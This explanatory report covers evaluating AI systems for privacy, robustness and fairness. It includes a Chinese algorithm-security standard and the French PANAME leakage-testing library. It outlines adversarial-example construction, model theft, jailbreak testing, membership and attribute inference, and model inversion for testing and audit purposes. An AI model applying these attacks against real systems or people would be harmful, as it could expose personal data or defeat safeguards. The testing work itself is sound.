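# Testing AI systems for privacy, robustness and fairness, from training data to live service

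## What is tested, by whom and at which stage

Third-party evaluation of an AI system is done by an organisation that neither made the system nor uses it. Testing laboratories, regulators, audit firms and university researchers do this work. Much of it concerns privacy, robustness and fairness: whether a system protects personal data, keeps working under attack or in changed conditions, and treats groups of people fairly. Some assessors look at one stage, often the finished model just before release. Others follow the system from the first design decisions to the services used alongside it in daily use, such as monitoring, logging and complaint handling.

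The methods come partly from ordinary software testing, but a learned model takes its rules from data. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), written for the UK's National Physical Laboratory, points out that a tester therefore has to examine the data as well as the software, and that the model's answers can change as it takes in new data. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), from the same laboratory, adds that developers judge a model by the proportion of decisions it gets right. A sorting program that puts one number in the wrong place has a bug, but a model that misjudges one case in twenty may be working as well as expected. Most test results for AI are therefore rates, which depend heavily on the cases the tester chose.

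In a hypothetical example, a software company trains a loan model on the records of past borrowers. The model scores each application from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a better chance of repayment. A bank buys the model and approves everyone who scores above a cut-off.

### Three properties in measurable form

Privacy needs separate tests for lawful handling of data and for leakage from the trained model. Tests of lawful handling check whether the company had a legal ground for using the borrowers' records, took only the fields it needed and kept them secure. Levene and colleagues suggest scoring a system on its compliance with the GDPR, the European data protection law, and on its record of consent, its security and its anonymisation. An assessor checks most of this in documents and databases. Even if a company handles every record lawfully, the outputs of the model it sells can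 reveal something about the people in the training data. Testers check for this leakage by attacking the model. In membership inference, for example, they try to tell whether a given person's record was in the training data. Differential privacy limits in advance what such an attack can achieve, by setting a mathematical bound on how much one person's data can change a result.

Robustness also has two parts, because inputs can change by intent or by accident. An applicant who discovers that moving money between two accounts the day before applying lifts the score over the cut-off has found an adversarial example. The usual measure of robustness to such attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the system fail. Change without an attacker is called distribution shift, and its effect is measured as the fall in accuracy between data like the training data and the data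 the model receives in use. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2023), the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes three forms of distribution shift. In covariate drift, the inputs change, for example when more self-employed people apply. In label drift, the mix of outcomes changes but the people with each outcome have the same profile as before, as when more borrowers default but the profile of defaulters stays the same. In concept drift, the link between input and outcome changes, as when higher interest rates make a given level of debt riskier.

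Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness measures. *Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook known as the Fair ML book, reduces them to three basic kinds. Write $A$ for an applicant's group, $R$ for the score, $Y=1$ if the applicant would repay and $\hat Y=1$ if the bank approves. Equal selection rates means that the bank approves the same share of each group:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=b)$$

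A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. In American discussions of discrimination law, a ratio under 0.8 is a common warning sign.

The equal error rates criterion compares people who would repay only with others who would repay, and people who would default only with others who would default.

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=b)$$
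$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0,A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0,A=b)$$

The first line equalises true positive rates and the second false positive rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call the pair "equalized odds" and the first line alone "equal opportunity". In a model that predicts loan repayment, the extra requirement of equalised odds concerns people who will default. Both definitions are easy to misstate in words. The ICO describes the extra requirement as an equal chance, for people who will repay, of being wrongly predicted to default. That chance is one minus the true positive rate, so the first line already covers it.

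Equal meaning of a score requires that applicants with the same score repay equally often, whatever their group:

$$P(Y=1\mid R=r,A=a)=P(Y=1\mid R=r,A=b)\ \text{ for every } r$$

These conditions conflict. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 800 of the first group and 500 of the second would repay. In both groups the bank approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, so error rates are equal. It then approves 760 people in the first group and 550 in the second, an impact ratio of 0.72. Approval also means different things: 95% of approved applicants in the first group repay, against 82% in the second. The share of approved applicants who repay is

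$$\frac{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot p}{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot p+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the group's repayment rate and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If both error rates match across groups and $p$ does not, the result has to differ, unless the bank never approves a defaulter. *Classification* has proofs that equal selection rates clash with each of the other two conditions under similarly mild assumptions.

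The best-known dispute over an algorithm's fairness concerns COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) recount how the news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's false positive rate was higher for Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same risk in each group. A later analysis with an auditing tool called AVOIR confirmed both claims, which were compatible because the two sides had applied different fairness criteria to the same data.

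Real credit scores show how much the choice can matter. A case study in *Classification* uses US Federal Reserve data from 2003 on 174,047 people, including each person's credit score and whether they fell seriously behind on a debt. With cut-offs set to maximise profit, Asian applicants who would pay on time had twice the approval rate of Black applicants who would. With cut-offs set to equalise selection rates, Black applicants who would fall behind were more than three times as likely to be approved as Asian applicants who would, though a loan they cannot repay may not benefit them.

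A lender also has trouble measuring some of this. It can compute selection rates on the day it makes its decisions, but error rates depend on who would have repaid, and, as the ICO notes, nobody observes what happens to applicants a lender refused. For the same reason, the lender can check whether a score means the same thing for each group only above the cut-off. To learn about people below it, the lender could approve a small random share of them and accept some defaults, or it could estimate the missing outcomes and accept the assumptions the estimate needs.

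### The loan model from design to retirement

Lists of life-cycle stages differ, but most run from design through data processing, model building, testing, deployment, operation and update to retirement. Much of a model's fairness depends on choices the company makes at the design stage, before there is a model to run. Nobody can observe creditworthiness directly, so the company picks something recordable to predict, say a payment 90 days late within two years. If past lenders recorded lateness more strictly for some customers than for others, the model will learn that difference in recording as well as the risk. Privacy problems begin when the company lists more fields than the purpose requires. Robustness suffers if nobody writes down the incomes, regions and economic conditions the model must cope with, because later testers then have no standard to test it against. At this stage an assessor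 can examine only documents, which should record the reason for each field, the choice of outcome to predict and the error rates the team declared acceptable. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a UK government framework for public services, puts such performance targets in the planning phase, before there are any results to fit them to.

Next the company assembles its data. Deleting the columns for sex and ethnicity does little to make the system fair, since many weakly related fields together predict both. The International Actuarial Association's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025) lists postcode, occupation, education and marital status among these stand-ins. It also warns that published statistics can breach the privacy of people in a small subgroup, even without names. Faults in format or range threaten robustness, and Adel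 and colleagues think silent inconsistencies may be worse than outright errors, because the algorithm still returns an answer. A tester who has the dataset can count missing values, compare the size of each group with the bank's customers, and try to predict ethnicity from the remaining columns.

During model building, a model can overfit by memorising particular borrowers. It then performs worse on new ones, and attackers may be able to extract the memorised details. The sign of overfitting is a gap in accuracy, such as 99% on the training data and 85% on data the model has not seen. A model can also learn unfair patterns from unexpected details. In an example from the ICO, a model links correct capitalisation in loan applications to creditworthiness and so penalises people with dyslexia. A tester who can vary one input at a time may catch this, but only if they think to vary the capitalisation.

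The developer's own testing can go wrong too. A developer who looks only at an overall error rate of 10% may miss a far higher rate for a minority. Testing a model on loans from the same years as its training loans reveals little about how it will perform next year, so actuaries also hold back an "out-of-time" set from a different period. If engineers copy customer files into a poorly secured test environment, the testing itself breaches privacy. An outside assessor can recompute the figures for each group, look for records that appear in both the training and test data, and check who had access to the files.

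At deployment the bank sets its own cut-off, connects an identity-checking service from another supplier and starts logging applications. The cut-off changes every group's selection and error rates. The logs hold personal data that the training set did not contain. The identity check can fail even when the model does not. Testing the model alone misses all of this, so the tester has to test the complete service, including how employees review doubtful cases.

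Once the system is in operation, the applicants change, and some applicants or their brokers learn which answers raise a score. Only approved applicants generate new repayment records, so the current model's refusals affect who appears in the next training set. Staff also override some scores, which can add or remove bias. The ICO recommends recording overrides and challenges made on grounds of fairness. An assessor can use these records and the logs to recalculate accuracy and approval rates for each month. Access records show who has been reading the applications.

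An update can make any earlier test result out of date. A model retrained on newer loans could leak different records, and its error rates are unmeasured. A supplier can also change a bought-in component without the bank changing its own software. The natural test is to run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. When the bank retires a model, training files, logs and copies of the model remain, and an assessor can check that the bank has erased or anonymised the personal data in them. If the bank falls back on an older model or on hurried manual decisions, it needs to run new robustness and fairness tests on those.

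### Who assesses, and what they produce

The developer tests first and can see the most, including records, code and discarded versions, but it also has a product to sell. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how commercial deadlines at the companies building the most capable AI put pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. A vendor of loan software also has deadlines and may face similar pressure.

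The bank, as the buyer, knows its own applicants and can test the model on last year's applications. This matters because the vendor probably did not train it on exactly that population. But the bank loses money mainly when borrowers default. Wrongly refusing an applicant loses it only a little interest, and the applicant may never complain, so the bank has less reason to look for that error. A third party has no sale or loan at stake and may have skills that both companies lack. Adel and colleagues also list drawbacks, chiefly that one more organisation handles sensitive data. A third party may also not be independent if the company can choose a lenient assessor.

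These bodies do different kinds of work. A laboratory tests the loan model when it submits 5,000 applications and reports the approval rates. A firm audits the model when it compares those rates, the bank's records and what its staff say with the criteria of a law or standard. If an outside firm then states in writing that the model meets specified requirements, it has certified the model. An authority accredits a firm by formally recognising it as competent and impartial. An accredited firm can still assess a bad model, so accreditation alone is no evidence about any particular system.

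This field has an international vocabulary, ISO/IEC 17000 (current edition ISO/IEC, 2020). Writers on AI use its terms loosely, so the label on a report is a poor guide to what the assessor did. The UK government's *Evaluation-driven approach* uses "testing" for the whole system and "evaluation" for the model inside it. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation running it, and "verification" for confirming a specific claim.

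### What the assessor can see

Access limits what any assessor can find out. The main distinctions, applied to the loan model, are these:

| Access | What the assessor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Approval rates by group; trial-and-error attacks |
| White-box | The model's internals, such as its parameters | Calculating which small changes raise a score fastest; studying how the model reaches it |
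| Documents, data and code | Training records, design papers, internal test results | Checking lawful handling; tracing a bias to its source |
| Staff | Interviews with developers and reviewers | Learning how people use the score and whether they follow the written procedure |

Vadlamani and colleagues find that an assessor's access to a system typically depends on their role. A company's own teams have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have partial (grey-box) access, and independent researchers and users have only black-box access.

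Researchers disagree about how much a black-box audit is worth. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, works for any type of model and is easy to repeat. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that assessors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the results depend on their guesses about where to look. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the system's answers to those questions alone. The two positions are compatible. Querying a system gives good evidence of how it behaves on those queries, provided that the interface runs the same version as the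 live service. The standard warning that test and live behaviour may differ is Volkswagen's diesel cars, which behaved differently under emissions testing than on the road.

"White-box" has no settled meaning either. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, it covers source code but typically not training data. Casper and colleagues put access to both in a separate category, "outside-the-box". This matters for the loan model, because an auditor with every parameter but no training records cannot tell whether the company collected those records lawfully. Interviews and internal documents fill other gaps, but the auditor then relies partly on what the company chooses to disclose. Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by how much the auditor must take on trust. Their top grade would rule out material deception by the company, and they judge the upper two of their four grades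 not yet feasible.

### What a sample can prove

Suppose a tester draws 300 of last month's applications at random, rewrites each address in a different but equivalent format, and finds that the decision never changes. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{300}$. This is about 4.9% when $p$ is 1%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

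In general, if there are no failures in $n$ trials, the upper limit on the failure rate $p$ is about $3/n$. This follows from setting $(1-p)^n=0.05$, which gives $p\approx -\ln(0.05)/n\approx 3/n$. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no complications in series of more than 30 patients.

Even after a perfect record on 300 applicants, the failure rate could be just under 1%, which would mean nearly 2,000 failures a year if the bank handles 200,000 applications. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials without a failure. The limit is higher for smaller groups. If 45 of the 300 applicants were over 65, the test would only put the failure rate for that group below about 6.7%.

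More importantly, the arithmetic holds only for inputs drawn the way the sample was. Last month's applications do not represent those the bank would receive in a recession, or from a region where it has yet to open a branch. Attackers also choose their inputs deliberately. If one possible application in 100,000 triggers a failure, 300 random trials will miss it 99.7% of the time, while someone who searches for it may find it in an afternoon and then reuse it. The risk from deliberate attack therefore depends on whether a weakness exists and how hard it is to find. A low attack success rate describes only the attacks that the tester tried, with the access and time available, and sets no upper limit on what a better attacker could do.

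Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state its assumptions and the conditions under which it is valid, and to lapse when those assumptions or conditions no longer hold. The address test would support the claim that reformatting an address rarely changes a decision, but only for the version the tester queried, the bank's cut-off at the time and applications like last month's. It would not cover leakage, fairness or next year's retrained model. Tests of real systems likewise need to be read as evidence for a particular claim about a particular version under particular conditions.

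## A Chinese standard that scores algorithms from design to update

The Chinese standard T/CSAS 0030-2025 gives assessors a list of things to check throughout an AI system's life and a way to combine the results. It is 四川省网络空间安全协会's *人工智能算法安全评估规范* (2025), in English the Sichuan Cyberspace Security Association's *Assessment specification for security of artificial intelligence algorithms*. The association published it on 28 November 2025, and it took effect on 29 December. It is a "group standard", the Chinese term for a standard issued by an association, and its use is voluntary. According to the association's drafting notes, *人工智算法安全评估规范编制说明* (2025), an institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group proposed the standard in August 2024 and led the drafting.

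### Six stages and their checks

The standard separates discriminative algorithms, which sort inputs into classes, from generative ones, which produce new text, images or other content. Each kind has its own chapter, with requirements for every stage and a check for each requirement. The loan model counts as discriminative, since it sorts applicants into approved and refused. These examples come from the discriminative chapter:

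| Stage | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Review the training data for sensitive information, gaps and imbalance between classes | Run data-audit tools; look for correlations that could cause bias or overfitting |
| Development | Train the model on adversarial examples | Attack the trained model and see whether its robustness has clearly improved |
| Testing | Keep test data separate from training data | Search both sets for overlapping records |
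| Deployment | Encrypt the stored model parameters | Try to break the encryption or read the parameters without permission |
| Operation | Monitor the running model for abnormal behaviour | Feed it test cases and see whether the monitoring notices them |
| Update | Keep earlier versions and a way to return to them | Carry out a rollback and see whether the system returns quickly to a stable state |

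The standard's list of stages omits retirement, although a general clause covers protecting data until it is destroyed. The standard covers supporting services broadly. The company must log important decisions, keep a register of bought-in components with their licences and repaired vulnerabilities, and maintain a library of attack tests, adding to it as new attacks become known. For generative systems, the assessor also poses as a user with a complaint and measures how long the company takes to respond.

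Most of these checks have no pass mark. The standard gives no figure for how much adversarial training should improve a model or how fast a rollback should be, so two competent assessors could disagree about the result of the same test. It attaches numbers to only four measures, all of which come from querying or attacking an existing model. The findings from each stage go into the written report but not into the formula for the final score.

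### Attacks with and without the model's internals

The standard requires both white-box and black-box attacks on discriminative models at the testing stage. White-box access here includes the training data, code and parameters, so an outside tester needs the developer's full cooperation.

The white-box procedure has eight steps. The tester loads a test dataset, then builds the model and loads its parameters. Next comes the choice of a loss function, normally the one from training, which measures how far the model's answer is from the right one. The tester calculates its gradient, meaning how fast the loss rises as each part of the input changes, and uses the gradient to construct adversarial examples. The last three steps are to run the model on these examples, collect its answers and calculate the measures. The simplest recipe for the construction step is

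$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

where $x$ is the original input, $y$ the right answer, $L$ the loss and $\varepsilon$ the size of the permitted change. On a loan application, this would move the declared savings, the age of the account and every other numerical field by a small step, each in the direction that pushes the model towards a wrong decision.

The standard does not prescribe this recipe or any other, and it sets no value for $\varepsilon$. A laboratory that permits changes of 5% will usually make a model fail more often than one that permits 1%, yet both will have followed the procedure. According to a note in the standard, adversarial changes are usually too small for a person to notice, which gives some guidance for photographs but very little for a loan form, where anyone can see that a number is different.

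In the black-box procedure, the tester studies the interface, builds a test dataset, constructs adversarial examples by trial and error, submits them, collects the answers and then calculates the measures. To construct these examples for the loan model, the tester could alter one field at a time and keep each change that moves the score the wrong way. Neither procedure requires the tester to adapt the attack to the model's defences, as a determined attacker would.

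### Four measures and four levels

The four measures include the attack success rate and the average number of queries an attacker needs before an attack succeeds. A third, the refusal rate, is the share of inputs that the model declines to answer, and it applies only to generative models.

Model-theft degree needs more explanation. A thief can send a model many inputs, record its answers and train a copy on them. The standard describes the theft degree as the difference in performance between copy and original, and credits the national standard GB/T 45225-2025 with the definition. Its formula, however, calculates how often they agree:

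$$\mathrm{MSD}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\delta(x)$$

Here $D$ is the test dataset, and $\delta(x)$ is 1 if the copy and the original give the same answer to $x$ and 0 otherwise. A perfect copy has a theft degree of 100% under the formula but zero under the wording, which describes a difference. The thresholds only make sense with the formula, because a lower number counts as better.

| Level | Attack success rate (discriminative) | Refusal rate (generative) | Theft degree | Average queries |
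|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | above 30% | below 30% | above 30% | below 5 |
| Standard | 30% or less | 30% or more | 30% or less | 5 or more |
| Enhanced | 10% or less | 90% or more | 10% or less | 10 or more |
| Strict | 5% or less | 95% or more | 5% or less | 30 or more |

The Sichuan association offers these figures as examples and tells assessors to set their own from users' needs or expert knowledge. If an assessor copied them, no model could fail, because the basic level has no lower limit and even a classifier that succumbs to every attack would be rated "basic". The standard intends the strict level for uses such as national security and the military, but an automated attacker can send 30 queries in moments.

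The average also depends on how many queries the tester tries before giving up. A tester who stops after 20 can't report an average above 20, however good the defences are. Testing for longer will break the model more often, but the later successes take more queries, so they raise the average and make the model look safer.

The theft thresholds hardly work for the loan model. If the bank approves 70% of applicants, a "copy" that approves everyone agrees with the original 70% of the time, which already puts the model at the basic level. A low figure would not be reassuring either, because a thief could turn a copy that agreed just 5% of the time into one that agreed 95% of the time by reversing its yes-or-no answers. The thresholds suit models with many possible outputs, and a tester of yes-or-no decisions would need to measure agreement beyond what guessing achieves.

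### What the weighted score hides

A single score lets a bank choosing between two loan models rank them at a glance. The tests are also cheap to run, since the basic setup needs only one or two Nvidia A100 processors, and the team can rent cloud machines instead. Others can repeat the tests because the assessor has to record inputs, outputs, settings and results. A mandatory annex settles some ambiguous cases in advance. For example, if a network fault stops the model from answering, that does not count as a refusal.

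These advantages are greatest when a company compares successive versions of one model on one test set, because only the model has changed. Comparing models scored by different assessors is riskier, since each may have built its own test set and chosen its own thresholds.

The overall score is a weighted sum of the scores on the individual measures:

$$S=\sum_i W_i I_i$$

Experts can set the weights $W_i$ by the Delphi method, in which they give their opinions over several rounds until they roughly agree. Without experts, the assessor may weight everything equally.

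An annex works through an example with a text-generating model. The test questions ask for prohibited content, and the model refuses 96% of them, which gives it 96 points. The assessors also train a copy on the model's answers and find a theft degree of 5%. As a low theft degree is good, this becomes 95 points. Five experts settle on equal weights after three rounds, so the overall score is

$$0.5\times 96+0.5\times 95=95.5$$

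The annex divides the overall scale into four equal bands: basic (below 25), standard (25 to below 50), enhanced (50 to below 75) and strict (75 or more). The model therefore falls in the strict band.

Now suppose that the model refuses every prohibited question but has a theft degree of 50%. Its scores are 100 and 50, and their average is 75, which is still strict. Judged on theft alone, it would be at the basic level, the lowest there is. With equal weights, refusal rate $R$ and theft degree $T$ in per cent, the condition for the top level is

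$$\frac{R+(100-T)}{2}\ge 75 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad R-T\ge 50$$

A model that answers half of all prohibited questions can therefore also be strict, provided that nobody manages to copy it at all.

Part of the problem is that the bands do not match the thresholds. A refusal rate of 75% and a theft degree of 25% each earn only the second-lowest level alone, but the average is 75, which earns the highest. Even with better bands, averaging would let a point gained on one measure make up for a point lost on the other, although they measure different things. Refusing prohibited requests protects the public, whereas resisting theft mainly protects the developer's investment, so making a model hard to copy does not help people harmed by its answers. Attackers can also practise on a stolen copy with full white-box access, so a bad theft result should lower confidence in the other results.

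A simple remedy is to let the worst result determine the level. The annex's model would still be rated strict, because both its results are strict, and the model with a theft degree of 50% would fall to basic. An assessor could probably use this rule without breaching the standard, since the bands appear only in the example.

The example also omits the number of test questions, and the standard sets no minimum. If there were 100 questions and the model refused 96, the 95% confidence interval for the true refusal rate would run from about 90% to 99%, which covers both the enhanced and the strict levels. The assessors would need roughly 1,500 questions to show with the same confidence that a model refusing 96% of them has a true refusal rate above the 95% threshold.

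### Bias, privacy and changed conditions

The standard's introduction lists four problems: algorithmic bias, adversarial attacks, privacy leakage and opaque decisions. None of the standard's four measures covers bias or privacy leakage. The theft degree concerns the secrecy of the model, not the privacy of the people in the training data, who could be exposed even if nobody can copy the model. The list of measures is open, so an assessor could add an impact ratio or the success rate of a membership inference attack, but doesn't have to.

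The loan model could therefore approve one group half as often as another without losing a point. The standard includes unscored checks for bias, such as a search for suspicious correlations at the design stage and, for generative systems, tests for biased content during development. None of these checks requires the assessor to compare selection rates or error rates between groups.

The standard gives more attention to privacy and includes some technical tests for it. For generative systems, assessors compare outputs with individual training samples to see whether the model has memorised them. Where several organisations train a discriminative model together without pooling their data, assessors try to reconstruct training records from the updates the organisations exchange.

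At the testing stage for generative systems, however, the check does not measure what the requirement covers. The suggested test under the requirement is a privacy-budget audit, which tests whether a model keeps to the limit ε that its developer has set under differential privacy. The corresponding check is to inspect the company's privacy records and confirm that it carried out an impact assessment, so a company with complete documents could pass even if its model leaks private data.

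The score only partly covers robustness. An annex includes a warning about test data that do not resemble the data in use, but no measure records how far accuracy falls when conditions change. A loan model could resist every attack and still fail in a recession. For generative models, the example thresholds use the refusal rate instead of the attack success rate. The standard includes jailbreak tests, in which the tester words a request to get round the model's restrictions, but the results go into a separate report on the model's defences. No measure penalises needless refusals, so a model that refused every question, including harmless ones, would score 100.

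The standard requires assessors to be skilled but does not require them to be independent. In the worked example, members of the development team test during development, and a third party comes in only for release testing, when it can read the records of earlier stages. Nobody outside the company has a role in the example once the model is in use or after an update.

### The national standards and CAICT's evaluations

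The Sichuan standard builds on two voluntary national standards. The first, *Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms* (2023), comes from China's market regulator (SAMR) and standards administration (SAC) and has the number GB/T 42888-2023. It took effect on 1 March 2024 and includes retirement in the life cycle. It has separate chapters for the technology and for the services that use it, so the company that built the loan model and the bank that runs it would face different requirements. Annexes add requirements and checks for online recommendation services. Providers can use the standard to assess themselves, and regulators can use it as a reference.

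The second, GB/T 45225-2025, concerns deep learning algorithms and is the source of two of the Sichuan standard's four measures. According to the drafting notes, it covers performance, reliability and explainability, and the Sichuan standard adds the assessment of security risks.

Some of the gaps in the Sichuan score may exist because other standards cover those topics. SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Trustworthiness Research Working Group*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists one Chinese standards project on privacy protection in machine learning, another on the robustness of neural networks, and a research report on fairness. If other standards deal with privacy, a buyer would also need the results under those standards, and a "strict" label alone could mislead.

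The best-known Chinese evaluations come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. In April 2021 it invited companies to submit products to its "Trusted AI" programme, according to MacroPolo's *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (2021). MacroPolo expected the first tests to be crude because concepts such as explainability were still hard to define. That July, CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) identified stability, explainability and fairness as the core issues.

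*Trustworthy AI framework and best practices* (Wang, 2023) describes CAICT's framework in more detail. The framework includes tests of robustness, security and fairness during development. For privacy, it lists a compliance review of how a company collects, uses and stores data, and recommends differential privacy, but it has no specific test for leakage from the finished model. It defines fair AI as AI that "treats all users fairly", without specifying whether testers should compare selection rates, error rates or the meaning of a score.

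A "Trusted AI" rating can also measure capability. The programme's evaluation of multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, began in January 2025 and has more than 30 capability indicators. SenseTime's *A First in China* announced that the company's SenseNova model had received the highest rating, Level 4+. SenseTime described strong results in understanding and generating content but reported no results for privacy or fairness.

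CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark, which it runs with an industry alliance, is closer to the Sichuan standard's concerns. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, describes more than a million test items and over 20 attack methods, covering prohibited content, data security and social ethics. CAICT acknowledges that the field has not agreed on test methods, datasets or measures, and that results from different organisations are hard to compare. This weakens the case for using scores to choose between products, at least until assessors share their test sets.

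CAICT does not make clear in its public invitations who pays for its evaluations. In 2026 one of its laboratories invited companies to join the first assessments of AI platforms for marketing and customer service. CAICT gave a registration deadline and a contact person but did not mention a fee or any plan to publish poor results. Participation was voluntary, so companies that expected to do badly could stay away. SenseTime publicised its top rating itself, but a company with a low rating has little reason to do the same.

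CAICT does publish some unfavourable findings. In November 2025 it released results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. Anyone can download open-source models, so an assessor can test them without waiting for a developer to apply. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. In one set of tests the models refused only 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes. On the Sichuan standard's example scale, that refusal rate falls in the second-lowest level, but averaging it with a perfect theft score of 100 would give 76.85, which falls in the highest level.

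## Testing whether a trained model reveals personal data

The Sichuan standard does not include leakage of training data in its score. In the European Union, whether data protection law applies to a model can depend on such leakage, because the GDPR covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. If the loan model counts as anonymous, the past borrowers whose records were used to train it have no rights over the model under the GDPR. The bank must still follow the GDPR when it handles new applicants' data.

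### When a model counts as anonymous

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the legal definition of personal data. The EDPB, which works to keep the application of the GDPR consistent across Europe, answered in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that this is not always so and that regulators have to decide case by case.

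Some models, such as a speech generator tuned to imitate one person's voice, can't qualify as anonymous because their purpose is to give out personal data. The loan model's purpose is to judge new applicants, but its parameters may still hold recoverable information about earlier borrowers. Before accepting it as anonymous, a regulator needs evidence that nobody is likely to extract a past borrower's data from the model itself or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. The EDPB wants both likelihoods to be "insignificant" for any person in the training data, so a low average risk across 100,000 borrowers is not enough if the model exposes one man with an unusual history.

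The regulator has to consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time, the available technology and whatever else they may know. A model that anyone can download may need tougher tests than one that only the bank's employees can reach. Filters on the model's answers make leakage through queries less likely but do not protect against someone who has the parameters. The EDPB sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", so the regulator must still use judgement even when a test result is precise.

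The EDPB names several attacks to test for: attribute and membership inference, exfiltration, regurgitation of training data, model inversion and reconstruction. It warns that withstanding well-known attacks shows resistance to those attacks only. It also wants documentation, including records of who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If a regulator can't confirm from these documents that the company took effective measures, it can find that the company breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

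A supplier may also wrap a model that leaks personal data in a system that blocks extraction, then claim that use of the whole system falls outside the GDPR. CNIL, the French regulator, accepts that this can sometimes be true. According to its *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR*, the supplier's analysis must then include the results of re-identification attacks on the system. CNIL also recommends giving users enough documentation to check the claim, which a bank buying such a system would need.

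### A shared tool for running the attacks

Few companies have staff who can run these attacks. In June 2025 CNIL and its partners began an 18-month project, PANAME, to build a software library for running them. CNIL explained in its launch announcement, *PANAME* (2025), that the research was scattered over many papers, that researchers' code needed a lot of work before a company could use it, and that nobody had standardised the tests. PEReN, a French government unit for digital regulation, took on most of the programming. The cybersecurity agency ANSSI contributed its knowledge of attacks on IT systems, and a research project led by the computer science institute Inria provided scientific direction.

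The partners looked for volunteers in early 2026 through a call for expressions of interest, CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026). Its annex explains the main attacks with examples. In attribute inference, the attacker knows a person's age, sex and postcode but not their income. The attacker submits the profile with an income of €20,000, then €80,000, and notes which version produces the more confident prediction. In model inversion, the attacker submits random noise to a face recognition model, which gives a 0.01% probability that the image shows Mr Dupont. The attacker changes the pixels in the direction that raises this probability, gets 0.05%, and continues until a blurred but recognisable face appears.

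In the income example, the model may be more confident in €80,000 because it memorised this person's data, or because most people of that age in that postcode earn about that much. CNIL counts only the first as attribute inference, but the attacker would see the same jump in confidence either way. To tell them apart, testers need to compare the model with a second one trained without that person. CNIL therefore asked the volunteers whether they could supply such models and, if not, whether the obstacle was computing power, code or something else.

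Testing for leakage can itself count as processing personal data. The unpaid volunteers had to use lawfully obtained models and data, work in a secure environment and limit access to authorised staff. They could not use the results to make decisions about any individual.

PANAME's first version came out on 7 December 2026 (Lausson, 2026, *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*). The library connects to the model, prepares the data, runs black-box and white-box attacks, calculates measures of risk and produces a report. Around thirty companies had tried it before release, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*. That account gives no leakage figures for any model, so PANAME is so far a working tool with no findings about the models in use.

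### Membership inference step by step

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the loan model trained on the record of one borrower, a self-employed diver who defaulted. The crude method is to submit the record and see how well the model predicts what actually happened, since models tend to do better on records they trained on. The usual measure is the loss,

$$\ell=-\ln p$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the true outcome. But some records are easy. Any sensible model will give a tiny loss to a salaried borrower with large savings who repaid, whether or not it has met that borrower before. A single cut-off for everyone would flag the easy borrower and miss the diver.

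A better attack asks whether the loss is low *for this record*:

1. The tester collects records like those in the training data and trains, say, 128 comparison models, each on a random half of them. About 64 of these models train on the diver's record and about 64 do not.
2. The tester calculates every comparison model's loss on that record. Suppose the losses cluster around 0.4 for models that trained on it and around 2.5 for the rest.
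3. The tester submits the record to the loan model, which gives default a probability of 61%. The loss is about 0.5.
4. The tester compares how probable that loss is under each of the two clusters:

$$\Lambda=\frac{p(\ell\mid\text{record in training})}{p(\ell\mid\text{record not in training})}$$

5. Using records that the developer confirms were not in the training data, the tester sets a threshold for $\Lambda$ that only one in 1,000 of them exceeds.
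6. The tester applies the threshold to records that were in the training data and reports the share it catches, which is the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

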